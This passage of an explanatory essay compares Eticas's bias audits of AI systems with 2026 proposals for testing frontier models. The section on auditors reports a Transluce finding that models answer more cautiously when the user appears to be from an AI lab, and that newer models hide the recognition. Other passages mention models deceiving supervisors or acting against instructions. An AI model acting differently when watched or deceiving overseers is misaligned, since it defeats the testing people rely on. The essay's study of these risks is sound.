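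Eticas is still working on a later version, dated 9 May 2026, and keeps the March text as the stable reference until that version is finished. Under the new version, auditors repeat any test whose results vary and record the worst run. They must also state how many prompts they used, since 94 per cent accuracy on 50 prompts is weaker evidence than the same figure on 5,000. Uses such as hiring and medicine get stricter thresholds, but Eticas has not yet published the threshold table, so outsiders can't check how a parity ratio of, for example, 0.83 becomes a severity score.

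### How food is regulated

Most food reaches European shops without a regulator approving it first. EU law makes businesses responsible for selling only safe food, and they must know who supplied their ingredients and which businesses bought their products. They register with the authorities, and many that handle meat, fish or milk need approval for their premises. They must also identify and control the steps where something could go wrong. A kitchen might set a minimum temperature for cooked chicken, measure it and keep records. Public inspectors visit, usually without warning and more often where the risk is higher, and they can order a recall or close the business.

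The EU requires prior approval only for some ingredients and foods, including additives, genetically modified food and "novel" foods that people in the EU hardly ate before May 1997. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks of each before the EU decides whether to allow it. Under separate rules, labels on most packaged food must list the ingredients, highlight allergens and give nutritional values.

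A shop may sell food with a Nutri-Score of E, but no label makes it legal to sell chicken contaminated with salmonella. Eticas's leaflet is more like the hygiene ratings that restaurants in Wales must display, which run from 0 to 5 and summarise an inspection. A rating of 0 does not close a restaurant. Inspectors need a separate legal power to do that, and the leaflet gives nobody an equivalent power over an AI system.

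Treating AI like food would therefore require more than a label. Most systems could launch without approval, but their makers would have to control the risky steps, and inspectors could arrive unannounced and stop a system. These rules would be weaker than the audit before sale that Galdon-Clavell demanded in 2022, but they would fit her point about ingredients and dishes, because food inspectors check the process as well as the product.

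### People who cannot use the label

A label protects people who can read it and choose something else. Someone with a peanut allergy can put the packet back, but a job applicant can't choose the employer's software, and a woman who reports violence to the Spanish police can't decline to be assessed by VioGén. An employer who reads the label may reasonably prefer a cheap system rated C to an expensive one rated A, even though applicants bear the errors.

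Galdon-Clavell's concept of "inherited liability" is a partial answer. A company that buys a biased system can be held legally responsible for the decisions it makes using that system, so it has a reason to read the leaflet. This works only if applicants find out what happened and take action, and most never will. The fields on appeals are more useful to applicants, because they help after a decision. But an enforced minimum standard protects people who have no choice of system much better than information for the buyer does.

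### New York's audit law

New York City has required published audits since July 2023 but has not set such a standard. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

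But the law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, which Galdon-Clavell cites in her own hiring study, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found that 5 per cent of 391 employers had posted an audit, and that 96 per cent of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The low posting rate does not prove that the other employers broke the law, since outsiders can't tell which employers use a covered tool. The high ratios are weak evidence of fair hiring, because employers with bad results have a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

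The rules also leave auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that a company may use data from any place and period, and that auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. In New York this can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

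*Applied and Filtered* shows what a broader audit can find. Galdon-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.00 per cent of women and 11.87 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although people of that age made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce.

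The study refines her food comparison by suggesting that an auditor needs to examine both the finished dish and the steps that produced it. In this case, the final result looked fine, but the earlier steps had problems. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so she could not show whether the software, the staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. The same candidate can also appear in many pairings, which probably makes the statistical tests look more certain than they are. The overall shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

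### Audits that meet the standard and still fall short

A more detailed standard may not solve these problems. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), Angela Jin, Alexander Asemota and colleagues studied software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixed DNA samples. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 describes how. The researchers read five test reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant while missing the standard's goals.

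One goal is to find out which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably, but none of the reports used the observed failures to set such limits. The analyst must also estimate how many people contributed to a sample. One laboratory's analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, yet two other laboratories tested the software with the correct number already entered. Several reports described false results as "not unexpected". Jin and colleagues blame wording that tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" a matter without saying what they must do.

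The study used the most permissive reading of the standard. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply with it, and three predated it. The study therefore shows what the wording allows but can't show how often laboratories exploit it. Even so, false assurance is a serious risk, because a judge may take compliance as a sign that the evidence is reliable. Galdon-Clavell's algo-score is open to the same problem, since it rewards developers for completing tasks without specifying how well they must do them.

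In most of the world, audits hardly exist. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), Galdon-Clavell and Alexandra Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The count may miss some local work, and it comes from an organisation that sells audits and wants funders to require them. But even if the true number were several times higher, most of these systems would still not have been publicly examined.

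### When the goal itself is wrong

An audit can show that a system works equally well for everyone even when the system should not be used at all. Galdon-Clavell concedes in the checklist that an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether that system should exist.

A good audit can catch part of the problem. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tried five targets and picked this one because the model predicted it best. Many children suffer severe abuse without entering such a programme, so the system was likely to overlook them. Eticas found the mismatch because it examined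 the choice of target as well as the error rates.

The checklist also covers whether the owner considered alternatives that would intrude less on people's rights. But an auditor has no authority to settle the political question of whether a government should score children at all.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who may hope for repeat business. The checklist adds to this conflict of interest because auditors are also expected to propose fixes and monitor them, so they may later have to judge their own advice. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The ban followed the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees.

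Eticas has a commercial interest in the rules as well as in the audits. It sells ITACA_144, a tool for complying with New York's law, and a fuller product that covers much of what Galdon-Clavell says the law leaves out. She is also president of the auditors' trade association, as she and Magaard disclose. These interests are a good reason not to let auditors write the requirements alone, but they don't make her criticisms wrong, and researchers with no stake in Eticas have made several of the same ones.

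Her first reply is that results should be public. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-scoring system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government fixed anything. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when patients may deteriorate. Anyone can read in it that, among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard want funders to require publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings.

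Prescribed methods also help, because an auditor who must apply a fixed threshold has less room to please a client. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems to stop companies from supplying flattering data. This is probably the most practical of Galdon Clavell's proposals, since even a small chance of re-examination gives companies and auditors a reason to be honest.

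External auditors work without the owner's money or permission. The methods on the checklist include interviews like those in the VioGén audit, automated collection of data from websites, data donations from many users, and fake profiles. For instance, auditors can create two profiles that differ only in gender to check whether a site offers them different jobs. According to Eticas Foundation's *Community-Led AI Audits*, Eticas has used external audits to study RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk of prisoners reoffending. It has also used them to examine prices on ride-hailing platforms such as Uber.

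In these audits, the auditors have access to less of the system, as the VioGén case showed, and they can have their own conflicts of interest. Eticas's partner in the ride-hailing audit was Taxi Project, which represents taxi drivers, Uber's competitors. Food regulation deals with the conflict more directly, because the public authority, not the owner, chooses which inspector visits a restaurant.

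## How her proposal differs from proposals for the most advanced AI models

Galdon-Clavell puts bias first among the dangers of AI. In a 2025 essay for Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, she compared it to gravity: "If your plane can't deal with gravity, you don't have a plane." People who want laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually start with other dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes human control.

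### Bias as gravity

Galdon-Clavell argues that AI systems find patterns in data and reproduce them. The most common patterns come from the majority, so the systems work well for typical people and badly for outliers, who become "Unhirable. Untreatable." She considers herself an outlier. Her grandparents were refugees, her mother had her at 14, and she had behavioural problems as a teenager. She doubts that she would have got so far if algorithms had judged her. She adds that anyone can be an outlier in some way, for example a patient with a common skin colour and a rare set of symptoms.

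In the gravity comparison, a plane's wings must produce lift for the whole flight because gravity never stops. The comparison is apt if bias comes from the way AI systems learn, because developers then have to keep correcting for it. But bias can be harder to notice. A plane's maker finds out at once if the plane can't take off, while a biased hiring tool can satisfy its buyers for years, so someone has to look for the bias.

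Her explanation in terms of majorities is also incomplete, because an algorithm can be biased against a majority. Mozilla opens its interview with her with the example of the British school-leaving exams of August 2020, which the government cancelled because of the pandemic. An algorithm calculated grades partly from schools' past results, and it disproportionately marked down pupils at state schools, who far outnumber pupils at private schools. An auditor who searched only for unusual people would miss this bias, but could find it by comparing outcomes between groups, as her own checklist requires.

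She told Mozilla that bias is "probably the most dangerous technical challenge in AI". Her essay also warns that discrimination has historically prepared the way for authoritarian rule. She does not appear to have published a view on human extinction, loss of control over AI or a pause in its development. Her priorities suggest that she differs from frontier-safety advocates, but she may rank bias first and still take the other dangers seriously.

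### Proposals for frontier models

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers.

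By September, Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that risk prevention needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control over the pace of development. The law would let the government block risky training. He still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

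The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, and those models do the same. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

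In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the promise hopelessly weak. He calculates that if humanity is six generations of models away from losing control, six 14-day waits would gain it 84 days. Amodei's recommended wait would gain it 360 to 540 days. A wait of either length works as a safety check if evaluators use it to study the model and the agency can extend it, but otherwise it only delays the same events.

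Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard warnings of an "existential threat to humankind" for years, and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media.

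A rival bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since its introduction. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, depending on the developer's size. The July version also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws. Transformer reports that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in force and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill has become law.

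### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have let outside evaluators in without waiting for Congress. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic promised this access in September. In October it gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

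In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can learn things outsiders cannot. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Eticas's external audits could not reveal how fast a company's research is progressing, but they need nobody's permission. The evaluators depend on voluntary agreements, though Schiff wants a law requiring all the companies to accept independent monitors.

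### The two approaches side by side

| | Galdon-Clavell | Frontier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Use of an AI system, especially in decisions about people | The computing power used in training, or the model's abilities |
| Main harm | Worse outcomes for some groups | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, runaway AI research |
| Evidence | Selection and error rates by group, interviews with affected people | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, access to staff and internal records |
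| Who tests | Independent auditors, with or without the owner's help | A public agency, licensed private testers, evaluators inside the company |
| When | During development, before sale and in use | During development, before release and before use in AI research |
| After a failure | Repairs, public results and a follow-up audit | The government can block training or release |

The evidence differs because the harms differ in frequency. A hiring filter makes thousands of decisions, so an auditor can count its errors. Frontier testers have no AI-assisted pandemics to count, so they have to infer the danger from what a model does in trials. Even if 10,000 independent test runs produce no failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail up to about 300 times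 a day.

Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool that shortlists 120 of 1,000 qualified men and 90 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Galdon-Clavell's auditor would find that the tool shortlists women at 0.75 times the rate of men, look for the cause in the training data and the model, and return after the launch to see how recruiters use the rankings. The frontier proposals would not cover the tool if its model fell below the computing threshold. If the company had built it on a frontier model, testers would already have examined that model, but only for four risks unrelated to fair hiring, and they would have finished before the company wrote the instructions that adapted the model for hiring.

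A large laboratory's new frontier model might be able to guide an amateur through producing a dangerous virus. Under Amodei's proposals, outside testers would look for this ability, and the government could block the model's release until its safeguards worked. Eticas's auditors would probably miss it, because a virus recipe could be accurate, free of stereotypes and equally available to everyone. Of the metrics in Eticas's 2026 leaflet for language models, the manipulation rate comes closest to the concerns of frontier testers, since a model that deceives its users might also deceive the people who supervise it.

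### The same comparisons for different dangers

Advocates of safety rules for the most advanced AI models use the same comparisons as Galdon-Clavell. In June Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI at its current stage was "cars, airplanes, or drugs", and he took the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aircraft regulator, as his model. Galdon-Clavell uses aircraft to illustrate a design problem, whereas Amodei uses them to argue for a regulator that can block a product from being used.

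The aviation regulator must approve an aircraft's design before it enters normal service, and it can ground a whole fleet if a fault appears later. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The case supports Amodei's demand for a power to reverse a release, but it also shows how a respected approval system can come to depend on the company it is supposed to check.

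Häggström instead compares developing advanced AI to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei wants the driver to slow down a little, when the only sensible course is to stop. A seatbelt makes a crash easier to survive, but it is little use to someone who drives into a canyon. If advanced AI poses that kind of danger, Galdon-Clavell's favourite comparison understates what safety requires.

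Others had applied the drug comparison to general-purpose models before these proposals. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It recommended approval gates at which developers would have to show that a model was safe enough to continue. A year later, the AI Now Institute objected that drug-style checks suit finished applications better than foundation models. That objection is strong for bias, which depends heavily on how an employer or hospital uses a model, but weaker for an ability such as designing a virus, which every application built on the model may inherit.

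Both sides also want more than testing. Galdon-Clavell complains that people wronged by AI have less recourse than buyers of faulty products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a company that complies with a safety law should still face claims for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because a catastrophe could leave a company owing far more in damages than it owns, or leave nobody to sue it.

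### Models that never go on sale

Product law can concentrate on the point of sale because a car seldom hurts the public before it is sold, but a frontier model can be dangerous before release. Thieves might copy it, it might act against instructions on the company's own computers, or staff might use it to build something stronger. A law that required approval only before release would not cover a model kept for internal use. Anthropic already treats internal use as a separate decision. The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as well as pausing general releases.

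Amodei's proposals came closer to addressing this problem during 2026. His June plan concentrated on release, while his November outline includes evaluators and a waiting period that apply inside the company. But the waiting period restricts only research that would make future models more capable, so staff could still give the new model other work on the first day. Someone would also have to decide whether a project to make models more reliable made them more capable too.

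In her comparison with medicines, Galdon-Clavell calls for control during development, which could cover internal use too. A laboratory might need permission before its staff use a new model widely, just as a drug company needs permission before the first human trial. But she wants monitoring mainly because harms appear when a system reaches the population, and a model used only by engineers has no applicants or patients whose treatment an auditor could compare. Auditors could follow her timetable for internal use, but they would need the methods used to test frontier models.

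Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than cars or aircraft. This comparison fits internal use better than a comparison with any consumer product does, because governments control who may possess enriched uranium whether or not the owner intends to sell it.

### Harmful systems below the threshold

A computing threshold excludes simple software, which can do great harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law that Anthropic supported, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original VioGen only added up weighted answers to a questionnaire, which any laptop can do, yet its score helped determine how much protection a woman received.

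Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used even simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system that divided people's yearly income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings, then claimed back welfare payments based on those averages. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year of work and then lost the job would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even while on benefits. The scheme unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, but a test of dangerous abilities would not have flagged it because the system was only averaging incomes.

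Supporters of the frontier proposals can reply that one law need not cover everything. Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to his four risks and protect it against political favouritism. A government that could ban a model for "bias" might ban one whose answers it disliked. That risk is a good reason to keep fairness out of the blocking power, but welfare and policing software still needs checks, and an auditor can compare its decisions with people's actual circumstances.

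Lawmakers may address only frontier models and believe they have dealt with AI as a whole. In a paper she co-wrote in September, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, notes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen studied bias in Facebook's advertising before she led responsible-AI strategy at its owner, Meta. She doubts that outside testers can change a company's behaviour unless other tools back them up.

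### Whether auditors can keep up

The frontier proposals depend on auditors whose methods are still unsettled. In September 2026 the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He thinks auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless to them.

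Chiodo fears that auditors with closer access, including a badge and a desk at the company, will make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Commercial auditors who depend on repeat business also have an incentive to hold back criticism. Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the companies' right to redact, although Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

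The models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied what it told them about the user. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user was described as being from an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

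Chiodo wants an equivalent of the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars, with samples taken when the model has no sign that anyone is checking. Eticas already uses fake user profiles and data donated by real users, so frontier testers could learn from Galdon-Clavell's tradition. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. That limitation is tolerable for a hiring tool, whose errors an employer can correct after the first hundred cases, but much more serious for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because even one case might do unacceptable harm.

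Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that part of the work. A statistician with good data can check whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, but a frontier audit may need specialists in biology, computer security and model training. The laboratories being audited want to hire the same people.
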